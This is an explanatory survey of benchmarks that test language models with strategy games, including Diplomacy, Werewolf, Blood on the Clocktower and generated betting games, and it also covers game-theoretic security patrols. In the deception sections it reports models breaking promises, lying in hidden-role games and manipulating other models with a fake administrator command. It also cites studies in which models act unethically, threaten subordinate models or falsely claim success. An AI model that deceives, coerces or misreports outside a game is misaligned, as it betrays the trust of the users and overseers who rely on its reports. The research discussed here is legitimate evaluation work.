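Testing one model on full games in the Diplomacy benchmark cost between $15 and $250, so Duffy and colleagues saved important positions and replayed a single turn 30 to 120 times under different conditions. This used about one eightieth of the text that full games would have needed.

In one such position, all six other powers considered Turkey an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one round of messages to improve relations, using a prescribed method such as reasoned argument, an apology or a lie. Mistral-Small played the other six. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Lies succeeded 11 percent of the time, and a fake administrator's command to answer "Yes, my liege" succeeded 31 percent.

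The experiment counted it as a success when a power changed its rating of Turkey from "enemy" to anything better, even if that power kept attacking. The replay stopped before anyone could discover the lie. In a full game, a liar may lose an ally two turns later, so a method that looks best in one turn could be a poor way to win. The experiment also measured the gullibility of only one small model.

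### Promises and broken promises

Every's newsletter item *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* described some models in this project's early games as master manipulators and others as true pacifists. To measure how often models broke their promises, Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o identify promises in eight games per model and compare them with the orders that followed. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 percent of its promises and Kimi-K2 51 percent.

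These numbers are much weaker evidence of deceit than they appear. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the players often failed by accident. Between 6 and 14 percent of orders in the benchmark were invalid, and support orders were especially error-prone. The four models tested broke about 66 to 76 percent of their promises of support, but only 10 to 30 percent of their promises to stay neutral. The researchers took this as a sign that models understand which promises would limit them most. But keeping a promise of support requires a correctly written order, while a model whose units hold by default keeps a promise of neutrality without trying.

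The reliability check has a similar weakness. It compared copies of GPT-4o run with different amounts of randomness and found that they gave the same label in 84 percent of cases, which doesn't show whether a person would agree with those labels.

Some betrayals are harder to explain as mistakes. As France, Kimi-K2 demanded that Italy withdraw its armies or face war. Italy, played by Devstral-Small, complied, but Kimi-K2 later invaded after writing in its diary that the move would disrupt Italy's southern holdings. In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and surrendered Constantinople to o3 in return for a ceasefire, although it could have defended the city. Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2 adjusts to the strength of its opponent, but two games are too few to establish this, especially since the powers and positions differed.

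### Which tactics go with success

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied how players talk instead of whether they win. They sorted messages by eight tactics:

- **Content:** discussing moves, sharing information about other players, and giving reasons.
- **Relationship:** building rapport, apologizing, complimenting, reassuring, and sharing personal thoughts.

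A message can contain several tactics or none. Three of the researchers labeled 128 messages by hand, then tested small language models as judges. Qwen3-8B came closest to their labels when it had both written instructions and examples. On average, the models agreed with the researchers moderately well, and better than paid crowd workers had.

The study measures agreement with a statistic called AC1, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The three researchers averaged 0.68 among themselves. A high AC1 can be misleading for rare tactics. Suppose two judges each find apologies in 5 of 100 messages, with only 2 messages in common. They still agree on 94 messages, including 92 that neither marked as an apology. AC1 is then 0.93, while Cohen's kappa, a more familiar measure, is 0.37. The researchers chose AC1 because kappa can be too low when a category is rare, but the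 judges in this example clearly disagree about what an apology is.

Li and colleagues then had the model label messages from 4,000 human games. Use of each of the eight tactics correlated with gaining supply centers in the same year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, 0.24, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in gains. But players who wrote more used more of every tactic. When the researchers adjusted for the amount of text, discussing moves and building rapport still correlated with gains, while reassurance, sharing information and personal thoughts correlated with losses.

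Eventual winners used more tactics than losers with the same number of centers, most clearly at five and six centers. That makes it less likely that winners talked more simply because they were ahead. But equal center counts can hide very different positions, so the adjustment doesn't show that rapport wins centers. A player with a promising attack has more moves to discuss, and others have more reason to be friendly to that player.

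The models wrote replies in 1,000 situations from the human games. All of them offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did. One model, distilled from a reasoning model, also differed from people more than the others did in how it discussed moves and shared information. Training on 18,420 messages from players who were gaining centers made the models' style more human. Nobody tested whether the training also made them better at Diplomacy, since they never played a full game. The labels can describe a negotiator's style but not its honesty, because a sincere offer of support and a false one both count as discussing a move.

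### Werewolf and individual ratings

Google and its partner Kaggle added Werewolf, a game whose rules make deceit part of play, to Game Arena alongside poker. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) describes it as a contest between an uninformed majority, the villagers, and an informed minority, the werewolves. The werewolves know one another and secretly eliminate a player each night. During the day, the remaining players talk and vote to remove a suspect. The villagers win if they remove all the werewolves.

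Werewolf players win or lose as a team, so a skilled villager can lose because the others vote badly. Playing many games with different teammates reduces this problem, but a rating also depends on which opponents take part, as it does in poker. Adding ten copies of an opponent that a model usually beats raises the model's average win rate, even though the model hasn't improved. Duplicates can distort Elo ratings too. *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu et al.) proposes ratings based on game-theoretic equilibria, which don't change when someone adds duplicates. Game Arena gives each model an "Equilibrium Rating", whose name suggests a similar approach.

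Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, both made by Google, held the top two places on January 22, 2026. Kelly credits them with noticing when players' votes contradicted their public claims. A single rating doesn't show whether a model does well by lying or by catching liars, and a model can be good at one but not the other.

Clocktower Radio, a leaderboard for Blood on the Clocktower, a more complex relative of Werewolf, reports win rates for the good and evil teams separately. Its top two models had almost identical ratings of 1,747 and 1,743. Kimi K2.6 won 76 percent of its games on the good team and 74 percent on the evil team, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 88 and 58 percent. The difference on the evil team could be chance, since Kimi K2.6 played only 34 matches and MiMo-V2.5-Pro only 26, but even a real difference would not be visible from the ratings alone.

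Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* likewise rates models by role in six-player Werewolf. GPT-5 came first, and The Decoder reports that it won 96.7 percent of its games. How much of that reflects skilled lying depends on the other players. *WOLF* (2025), by Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, labels individual statements as deceptive or honest from both the speaker's side and the listeners', and finds that models deceive convincingly but detect deception poorly. A werewolf's win may therefore owe more to the villagers' failure to spot lies than to its own skill.

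Researchers have since tried to measure the effect of single messages. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) records what an observer believes about both the accuser and the accused before and after each accusation. This can reveal an accusation that backfires, which a final score would miss. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) looks for wording that distinguishes the roles in Chinese-language games, but cautions that its measures aren't validated as signs of deception. A werewolf can say many true things, so wording typical of the role isn't necessarily a sign of lying.

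### Conspiracies among copies

The most capable play so far appears in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026), which reports 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower with copies of one model as the good team and copies of another as the evil team. This design avoids having to divide credit among teammates, but it tests cooperation only between copies, which may be easier than cooperation with strangers. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which corresponds to winning 92 percent of their games.

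In one game, Astra played the Demon, the evil leader, and claimed to be an Investigator, a good player who receives clues about evil ones. An evil teammate whose power worked even after death suggested that Astra accuse him. The good team executed the teammate, and another good player's power then confirmed that he had been evil. Astra became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played an evil character who would become the Demon if the current Demon died. The character joined the vote against the real Demon and proposed that, if the game continued afterward, the town should execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. That player really was the Saint, so executing him would make the good team lose. He accepted the proposal because he expected the Demon's death to end the game.

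Patel picked these games because they were impressive, so they show what the models can do but not how often. Both plans still depended on predicting what other players would infer from a future event, which is much harder than denying an accusation.

### Does permitted lying predict other lying?

Kelly calls Werewolf a secure environment for safety research because developers can test a model's ability to deceive without real-world stakes. Lies in the game harm nobody outside it, but a model could later use the same skill elsewhere. Developers who train on successful games may reinforce convincing lies, and those who choose between models by their Werewolf ratings may favor better liars even without training on the game.

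*Multi-Agent KTO* has language models play Werewolf extensively, sorts their responses into desirable and unacceptable ones, and trains the models further on the sorted responses. For a werewolf, a desirable response will often be a deceptive one. Such training could therefore teach a model to deceive, but this doesn't show that the habit would spread to other tasks. The model might instead learn that lying is acceptable only in games, as human players do.

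A model's ability to lie is separate from its willingness to lie. A werewolf that refuses to lie is playing badly, so willingness to lie in that role mainly shows that the model follows the rules. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing behavior under different incentives as one way to identify strategic deception. Werewolf allows a simple version of this comparison, because a model has an obvious reason to lie as a werewolf and much less reason as an ordinary villager. Lies told as a villager would therefore be stronger evidence about its general honesty.

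*LieCraft* (Olson et al., 2026) placed a hidden-role game in ten realistic settings, including childcare, hospital resources and loan decisions. It measured how often models chose to defect, how well they lied and how accurately they accused others. All 12 models were willing to act unethically, conceal their intentions and lie. This suggests that a serious setting isn't enough to stop models from lying. But the settings still had a game's rules and rewards, so the models may have treated them as games.

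*Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (Compassion in Machine Learning, 2026) describes a test without hidden roles, in which a model managed another model that refused to do a task. The researchers recorded whether the manager made threats and whether it lied about the result. The results differed clearly between developers, and Anthropic's models neither threatened the subordinate nor falsely claimed success. Yet Claude Opus 5.5, also from Anthropic, devised the trap for the Saint. The two experiments used different models, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the view that a model can lie skillfully when the rules call for it and still report its work honestly.

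None of these studies compares how the same models rank in a game that permits lying and in ordinary work that doesn't. Such a comparison would need to include models before and after training on the game, because even if the two rankings correlate only weakly among today's models, rewarding successful lies could still make a particular model less honest.

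## Whether scores carry over to unfamiliar games and other tasks

When Google presented Game Arena as a measure of a wide range of skills, it assumed that a model that plays poker or Werewolf well will also do well in unfamiliar situations. Some researchers have tested this assumption by checking whether a ranking from one set of games predicts results in other games. Others have trained models on games and checked whether the models improve at other tasks, usually mathematics.

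### Three objections to fixed games

*GenStrat* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) makes three objections to ranking models on a fixed set of games. Strategy for well-known games is widely available online, so a model may have learned it in training, a problem known as contamination. Fixed games also saturate, which means they no longer separate the best models once those models play nearly perfectly. Finally, a score under one set of rules doesn't show how a model would do if the rules changed.

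All three objections apply to early collections of games. *GTBench* (2024) used ten well-known games and found that language models failed at deterministic games with no hidden information but were competitive in games of chance. Luck may explain part of this difference, because it lets a weaker player win more often.

Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid contamination in *GameBench* by picking nine games that, as far as they knew, had no published strategy guides or dedicated strategy forums. They included Hive, Santorini and Codenames. GPT-4 scored below random play, largely because it lost every match of one game. It scored above random play when it reasoned step by step before moving, but still far below the human players, who played only a few matches.

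When the researchers asked GPT-4 about these games, it already knew the rules, so it might have read about strategy too. Costarelli and colleagues proposed testing this by giving the model a strategy guide and measuring how much it improves. A guide should help more in a game whose strategy the model hasn't learned.

*Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) instead introduces a new game, TCG-Bench, in which two players use cards to reduce each other's 10 life points to zero. The researchers published the program that runs the game but kept the 30 test cards private. Testing a commercial model still means sending it the card descriptions, but if the cards leak, the researchers can replace them without changing the program.

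TCG-Bench also has an opponent that the researchers can make stronger. For each legal move, the opponent plays the rest of the game at random a set number of times, then chooses the move that won most often. The 17 models won 36 percent of games on average when the opponent tried each move once, 13 percent when it tried each five times and 2.5 percent at 1,000 times. These models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 Mini, are well behind today's best, but the test leaves plenty of room for stronger models to score higher.

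To see how much contamination matters, Alrashed and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 examples of good play mixed with 8,000 ordinary examples. Its win rate rose from 16 to 30 percent. A little exposure to a game can therefore nearly double a score, though not necessarily through memorization. The model may have learned some strategy, or only how to write its moves in the required format, which could raise its win rate because the test replaces unreadable moves with random ones. Training a second model only on ordinary examples would have helped separate these explanations.

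### A generator of unfamiliar betting games

GenStrat answers the three objections by producing new games on demand. Every game in its main collection is a two-player zero-sum betting game with hidden cards, a family that includes Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. The generator uses a random number to choose the deck, the number of private cards, the betting order and how hands score. It can add auctions, rounds in which both players act at once, chances to look at an opponent's card, and phases that occur only under certain conditions. It then combines descriptions of the parts into a rulebook.

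In one of these games, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight, antes 3 of its 10 chips and bets. Each player may then look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50 percent chance of having to pay a chip. After another card and more betting, the players may have to choose at the same time between Press, Hold and Bluff. The higher total of card ranks wins, but a pair of Jacks adds 3 points and each King subtracts 3, so someone who had memorized poker strategy would still have to work out what a good hand is.

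The generator rejects games that are too long or that favor one seat too heavily, among other faults. It kept 2,000 of 12,351 candidates, and the researchers picked 50 that differed from one another as much as possible. They then measured five kinds of complexity by simulating play between simple programs, so the measurements don't depend on how language models performed:

- State space is the number of distinct situations a player can face, on a logarithmic scale.
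- Temporal contingency is how much the comparison between actions depends on what happens later. It is high if, for example, betting beats checking when the next card is good and loses to it otherwise.
- Opponent dependence is how much that comparison changes from one opponent to another.
- Private information is how many more chips a simple search program wins when it takes its own cards into account.
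- Precision is the cost of a slightly wrong choice, such as betting 4 chips when 5 would be best.

Twelve models played 40,412 matches. Each match was a single deal, and the same two models then replayed it with the seats swapped. Nine of the models played in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September. The models saw the rulebook, what had happened so far and a list of legal actions, but had no memory of earlier deals.

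Shadarevian and colleagues rated the models by their chip margins, counting a win of 3 chips as 6 because the opponent loses 3. GPT-6 Astra came first with +0.72 and Llama 3.3 70B last with −2.56, so Astra would be expected to win about 1.6 chips per match from Llama. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at +0.63 or +0.64, are too close to Astra to rank. The ranking also depends on what is counted. When the researchers used wins from the same matches instead of chips, the new order had a rank correlation of only 0.77 with the old one, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

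Harder games separated the models more. The gap between the best and worst models on the eight most complex games was 1.7 times the gap on all 50. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers had fitted their overall complexity score to the models' results. But choosing the eight games by temporal contingency alone, without using any results, gave a ratio of 1.6. Larger payoffs explain some of the difference, since adjusting for the size of each game's payoffs reduced the ratio to 1.35. The generator can therefore postpone saturation by producing harder games.

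Performance also varied with the rules. The six strongest models led the three weakest by 1.89 points more in the third of games with the highest temporal contingency than in the third with the lowest. The lead shrank as opponent dependence rose. Part of this pattern may come from reading ability. Games with more possible situations have longer rulebooks, and adjusting for length cut Llama's disadvantage in such games by more than half.

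With generated games, unlike poker, the rulebook may not fully match the program. Of the 50 rulebooks, 34 left out or misstated a detail, such as whether a prize let a player see a random card. When the researchers corrected the text and reran some of the matches, no model moved by more than one place in the ranking.

### Near-perfect play in the games small enough to solve

The researchers calculated equilibrium strategies for 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against them. The five strongest models broke even, losing 0.004 chips per deal on average, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a chip. The three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. In full-scale poker, by contrast, no language model had yet broken even against a near-equilibrium program.

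On 24 of the solved games, the researchers also calculated the regret of every decision in the tournament, meaning the chips it gave up if both players followed the equilibrium for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra's decisions had zero regret 99.1 percent of the time. For the strongest models as a group, the share fell from 98 percent on the easiest third of the 50 games to 93 percent on the hardest third. The 93 percent figure is based on only two games, because the other 14 in that third were too complex to score. The best models have already mastered most of the games that can be checked against perfect play.

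A strategy can be unsound even if every decision in it has zero regret. The Kuhn poker player who never bluffs with the Jack, for example, would score 100 percent on this measure. To find out whether models mix their actions, Shadarevian and colleagues gave them the same situation ten times wherever the equilibrium requires a mixture. No model mixed its actions as the equilibrium requires, and Astra changed its answer in only 9 percent of these situations.

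This was a small mistake in these games. If Astra played perfectly everywhere else, an opponent who knew its habits in these situations could win only about 0.02 chips per deal from it. The same figure was 0.06 on average for the top models and 0.13 for the weakest. Predictable play could lose much more over a long match.

### Predicting results in new games

The most direct test of transfer was to predict results in games no model had played. The researchers used three sets of new games, each less like the original 50 than the one before:

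| New games | Rank correlation with the 50-game results |
|---|---|
| Ten more betting games from the generator | 0.96 |
| Ten generated card games without betting | 0.83 |
| Six games of other kinds, taken singly | 0.66 to 0.88 |
| The same six games, combined | 0.95 |

The researchers fixed their predictions for the ten betting games before any matches were played. The last six games were three card games, a board game with hidden territory, a repeated market in which two firms compete, and a contract negotiation over four issues. The ranking carried over to the market and the negotiation, which are general-sum games, meaning that both players can gain.

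A model that is better at everything would also be better at games, so the researchers compared their ranking with scores from LMArena, the chatbot-voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Those scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the combined results of the six new games. After the researchers controlled for them, the correlation between the 50 games and the six new ones was still 0.90. With only ten models, the true correlation could be as low as 0.34. The researchers calculated the 0.90 after their preplanned test, which used three of the six games and gave 0.98.

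These results are good evidence that strength in one small two-player game predicts strength in another, even when the second has no cards or bets. Familiarity with poker doesn't seem to explain this, because games that resembled Kuhn or Leduc poker reproduced the ranking no better than others did, once the researchers allowed for complexity. But LMArena scores mostly reflect which answers people prefer to read, so controlling for them doesn't rule out that the models' order in both sets of games comes mostly from careful reading and arithmetic rather than strategic skill. Controlling for performance on difficult reasoning problems would be a stricter test.

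The high correlation also depends on the models' wide range of ability. Scores easily separate GPT-6 Astra from Llama 3.3 70B, but GPT-5.4 fell from second place on the 50 games to fourth on the six new ones, behind two models with almost the same scores. Results from a single game can be even less reliable. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first of ten in the board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth in the three card games.

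These results don't show how a model would do in a long game. In the main tournament, a model made an average of 2.4 decisions per match, while Stratego can require hundreds. A model that rarely makes mistakes over two or three decisions could still fail to follow a plan over 200. The results also don't cover the alliances that matter in Diplomacy. The models always chose from a list of legal actions, so the tournament didn't test whether they could generate options themselves, as they would need to in most situations outside games.

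The tournament also gave models little chance to learn about an opponent, since they remembered nothing between deals. In a separate experiment, models played against fixed programs and won 0.72 more points per match when the researchers told them the program's strategy. On a scale from the worst possible response to the best, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.71 when the strategy was hidden. Both played almost perfectly when they knew it, scoring about 1, but the experiment didn't test whether they could discover a strategy over many deals.

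### Training on games to improve at mathematics

Models can rank similarly in two games even if practicing one doesn't improve play in the other. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of practice by training language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple trading game, then giving them problems in mathematics and science. The training included no such problems.

One model played both sides of each game and wrote out its reasoning before every move. After each game, training made everything the winner had written more likely and everything the loser had written less likely. Because moving first can be an advantage, the researchers subtracted the average result for that game and seat from each result. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, a first player who wins 60 percent of games averages +0.2, so a win counts as +0.8 and a loss as −1.2. Without this correction, the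 models gradually stopped reasoning and wrote only their moves.

The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. For comparison, the researchers also trained copies of each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
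| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in answering questions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points from self-play, while the other two, which already had such training, gained 2.0 and 1.4. This suggests that much of the gain comes from getting a base model to use abilities it already has. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games together, and such a small game seems unlikely to have taught the model much new mathematics.

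Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Random opponents brought no improvement, and a fixed language model helped only until the learner found ways to exploit it. These controls show that the choice of opponent matters, but they don't show that games are better training than other material.

Later work reproduced only part of the gain. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran the published SPIRAL code on Qwen3-4B-Base. The average over the same eight tests rose by about 4.4 points, compared with 10.5 in the original experiment. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the score stayed at 10 percent, where the original had gained 10 points. On those from AMC 2023, it fell from 50 to 45 percent, where the original had gained 19 points. Both of these tests are small, and the fall on AMC amounts to two questions, but the science and general knowledge scores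 clearly rose. The rerun also served as the baseline for a competing method, so the researchers had less reason to seek the best possible results from it.

The paper's own method did better, raising the average by about 10 points. It used GPT-4 to reward reasoning in the games that was abstract and that developed from one move to the next. The model learned partly from GPT-4's assessment of its reasoning, so the improvement can't be credited to the games alone.

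*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a model that had already been trained to reason, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi. The model got better at larger games of the same kinds, including a gain of 28.7 percent in Leduc hold'em. Its average on seven reasoning tests rose only from 60.7 to 62.8, and most of that gain came from one test of algebra word problems. Its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 39 to 35 percent, and to 34 percent when it trained on Kuhn poker alone. The SPIRAL method raised the same model's average by 3 points.

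The strongest comparison so far is in *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Language models wrote 26 new games, and as a check, a second model programmed each game independently from the same description. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then played the games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning. Other copies of the smaller models learned from Qwen3-32B's reasoning on SPIRAL's three games, or on ordinary logic and mathematics problems. All had the same amount of training text. The table gives average scores on 13 reasoning tests.

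| Model | Before training | Ordinary problems | SPIRAL's three games | Generated games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 15.3 points from training on ordinary problems, compared with 17 from the generated games. Most of the benefit therefore comes from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, regardless of its subject. The generated games had a small advantage on three of the four models. Training on SPIRAL's games did not improve Mistral-Nemo, and ordinary problems helped it much more than either set of games.

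The variety of games mattered more than the amount of play. With the same number of recorded games, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1 after training on 4 families of games and 63.5 after training on 23. When it trained on all 29 families, its scores stopped improving after about 1,000 recorded games.

Li and colleagues then let the trained models play the generated games against themselves, without the teacher. With their own training method, this added 0.3 to 2.8 points, but with SPIRAL's, two of the four models got slightly worse. In the earlier experiments on models that could already reason, self-play also added no more than about 3 points. Practice at small games can improve a model's mathematics a little, but a model that gets much better at a game may hardly improve at anything else.

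## Comparison with security problems

Police officers and park rangers face a problem that resembles a game with hidden information. They can't guard everything at once, and if their patrols are regular, an attacker can predict when to strike. Random patrols, like bluffs in poker, work best at particular frequencies, and since 2007 several US agencies have used game theory to calculate those frequencies. Their experience shows how well the methods work in situations that don't have written rules.

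### The value of committing first

Patrol planners usually use a Stackelberg game, in which one player (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other (the follower) observes it and responds. The follower learns the leader's probabilities but not the outcome of each random draw. Someone who watches an airport for months may learn how often dogs patrol each terminal, but not where they will be tomorrow.

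In the following game, the first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower prefers Right and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to an even mix of Up and Down, the follower expects half a point from either choice, and the leader averages 2.5 if the follower plays Right. This relies on the follower breaking the tie in the leader's favor, but the leader can make Right strictly better for the follower by playing Up 49 percent of the time, which still earns the leader 2.49.

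Commitment helps here because the players' interests are not completely opposed. In a two-player zero-sum game, the best strategy to commit to is an equilibrium strategy. A poker player with an exact equilibrium strategy could publish it without losing or gaining anything.

Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, define the standard security game. A defender has a few guards for many targets and covers target *i* with probability *c*. If the attacker chooses that target, the defender's expected payoff is

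*c* × (payoff if covered) + (1 − *c*) × (payoff if not covered).

The attacker's expected payoff has the same form as the defender's but uses the attacker's own values. The attacker picks the target that maximizes this payoff, and the defender chooses the coverage anticipating that choice.

Unlike a Stratego player, the attacker makes only one decision in this model. The problem is difficult because there are so many possible schedules. Each air marshal, for example, must fly a route that returns to its starting point. According to *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017), the earlier method for scheduling marshals could handle up to 200 flights, while about 3,500 international flights left the United States each day.

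The model also assumes that the attacker observes the defender's strategy, and *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) acknowledges legitimate concerns about whether the model fits every case. In the game above, a follower who can't see the commitment has good reason to expect Up and play Left. A leader who plays the even mix then averages 0.5, less than it would get without trying to commit.

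### When the payoffs are wrong

The rules of poker determine exactly how many chips each player wins. In a security problem, somebody has to estimate what each target is worth, and a strategy that is optimal for those estimates can perform poorly if they are wrong.

Suppose one guard protects two targets that the defender values at 4 and 1, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The guard should cover the first target 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent. The defender then loses an average of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 if the attacker chooses the first target and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 if the attacker chooses the second.

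If the second target is really worth 3 and the attacker knows it, the attacker will choose it, and the expected loss is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. With the correct values, the defender would guard the two targets about 57 and 43 percent of the time and reduce the expected loss to 1.71. Even tossing a coin to decide which target to guard would limit it to 2. The original strategy has an exploitability of zero in the game the defender solved, but 0.69 in the game the attacker is playing.

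ARMOR, a program that began scheduling vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007, depends on estimated payoffs. Its developers obtained these from airport safety experts, who based them on how many people an attack might kill. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) warn in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that arbitrary changes to the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily.

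As a check, they multiplied the defender's loss from every successful attack by four. The schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed only slightly with two. But this test doesn't change the targets' relative values. In the two-target example, multiplying both losses by four would also leave the coverage at 80 and 20 percent, while correcting one value from 1 to 3 changes it considerably.

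The assumption about how attackers break ties mattered less. Taylor and colleagues compared attackers who broke ties in the defender's favor, at random, or against the defender, and found similar payoffs.

### Airports, flights and ports

Taylor and colleagues also calculated that three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR protected the airport better than six teams assigned to targets uniformly at random. They used the same estimated payoffs that ARMOR had optimized for. In the two-target example, the 80–20 split would also score far above a coin toss under the estimated payoffs, even though the coin toss does better with the true values.

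Evidence from the airport is harder to interpret. In January 2009, officers found firearms at seven stops, and Perrault and colleagues report that seizures of guns and drugs rose significantly after ARMOR arrived. But the airport's security budget had also grown. Instead of running one checkpoint a day in a fixed sequence, the airport now ran several and moved them during the day. With more checkpoints, officers would probably have found more guns under any schedule. People who carry guns or drugs are also not necessarily planning the attacks ARMOR was designed to prevent.

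A direct test would switch the system on and off and compare the number of attacks. Taylor and colleagues consider this impractical at best and unethical at worst. Attacks are also so rare that the test would take a very long time to show a difference. Nobody can count the attacks that people were deterred from attempting. Police also often treat the relevant arrest records as sensitive.

The Federal Air Marshal Service adopted a similar program, IRIS, in 2009. The Transportation Security Administration evaluated it and found it useful. An evaluation of PROTECT, which schedules Coast Guard patrols, showed that patrols became less predictable. The Coast Guard also reported more illicit activity in the port, without using additional resources. Perrault and colleagues present this increase as a success. It may mean that patrols were catching more, but a rise in crime would also have increased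 the reported activity.

### An experiment on fare evasion

Fare evasion does far less harm than terrorism, but it happens often enough for researchers to count cases. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) reports one of the first controlled field tests of a security game, which dealt with fare evasion on the Los Angeles Metro. The Metro had no ticket gates, so officers inspected passengers on trains and in stations.

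The first schedules failed because officers couldn't always follow them, whereas a poker player can always carry out a legal action. Officers stopped to write citations or deal with emergencies, missed their next train, and then had no instructions. This happened in four of five trials. The researchers therefore modeled possible delays and computed a plan for every place an officer might be at each time. After an interruption, an officer could request a new schedule on a smartphone.

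The experiment ran for 21 weekdays in 2013 on one line. Two-officer teams followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and uniformly random schedules on the other 10, without knowing which kind they were following. The table gives averages per 30 minutes, where captures are warnings, citations and arrests.

| Schedule | Passengers checked | Captures | Captures per 100 passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
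| Game-theoretic | 96.8 | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| Uniformly random | 60.9 | 9.6 | 15.7 |

The game-theoretic schedules led to significantly more captures, even though officers improved the random schedules by moving to better locations on eight of the ten days. But the share of checked passengers who were caught was almost the same under both. The whole gain came from checking more people, because the model sent officers to busier trains and stations. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that sending officers to the most crowded places might have done as well for a few weeks.

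Patrols are randomized because regular passengers would eventually learn a fixed pattern. Three weeks of short patrols gave passengers little chance to learn one, so the experiment tested how well the schedules caught people but not how well they deterred them. The researchers proposed a year-long trial to measure how riders adapt, but noted that security agencies usually avoid long experiments because they interfere with daily work.

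### Attackers who make mistakes

Designers of a poker program can safely assume a perfect opponent, because in a two-player zero-sum game an opponent's mistakes can only help the program. In security games, an opponent's mistakes can hurt. In the first example, if the leader plays Up 49 percent of the time, a follower who mistakenly plays Left lowers the leader's payoff by 2 points. Researchers have therefore tried to predict how people choose targets.

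A common model of the attacker is quantal response, in which the attacker chooses each target with probability proportional to e^(λ × *U*), where *U* is the expected payoff from attacking it. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes λ as a measure of rationality. Suppose the guard covers two targets worth 4 and 1 equally often, so that attacking them earns 2 and 0.5 on average. With λ at 0, the attacker chooses at random. The attacker picks the better target 82 percent of the time with λ at 1, and 99 percent of the time with λ at 3. Diplodocus, the Diplomacy program, models human play with a similar formula, but there a larger λ means more imitation of people.

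Quantal response assumes that people calculate expected payoffs correctly and then choose imperfectly. A later version, subjective utility quantal response, replaces the expected payoff with a weighted sum of the coverage, the reward for success and the penalty for failure. Researchers estimate the weights from people's choices, so the model can represent people who give too much weight to guards or to large rewards.

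The alternative is to avoid predicting the attacker. A method called MATCH limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker departs from its best choice. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) reports that MATCH had beaten the leading method that modeled the attacker. In the paper's experiments with human subjects, however, the subjective-utility model significantly outperformed MATCH.

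Nguyen and colleagues also tested security intelligence experts, who played more rationally than online workers. Their model still did better than assuming perfect rationality, though its advantage over MATCH was more limited. This is better evidence than a test on online workers alone, but the experts were playing a laboratory game, so it doesn't show how well the model predicts which targets terrorists choose.

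Taylor and colleagues had earlier tested ARMOR in a game where subjects tried to steal gold guarded by pirates. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform randomization in every condition, whether subjects could see the defender's strategy perfectly, partly or not at all. Strategies designed to exploit people's weaknesses did even better against some subjects.

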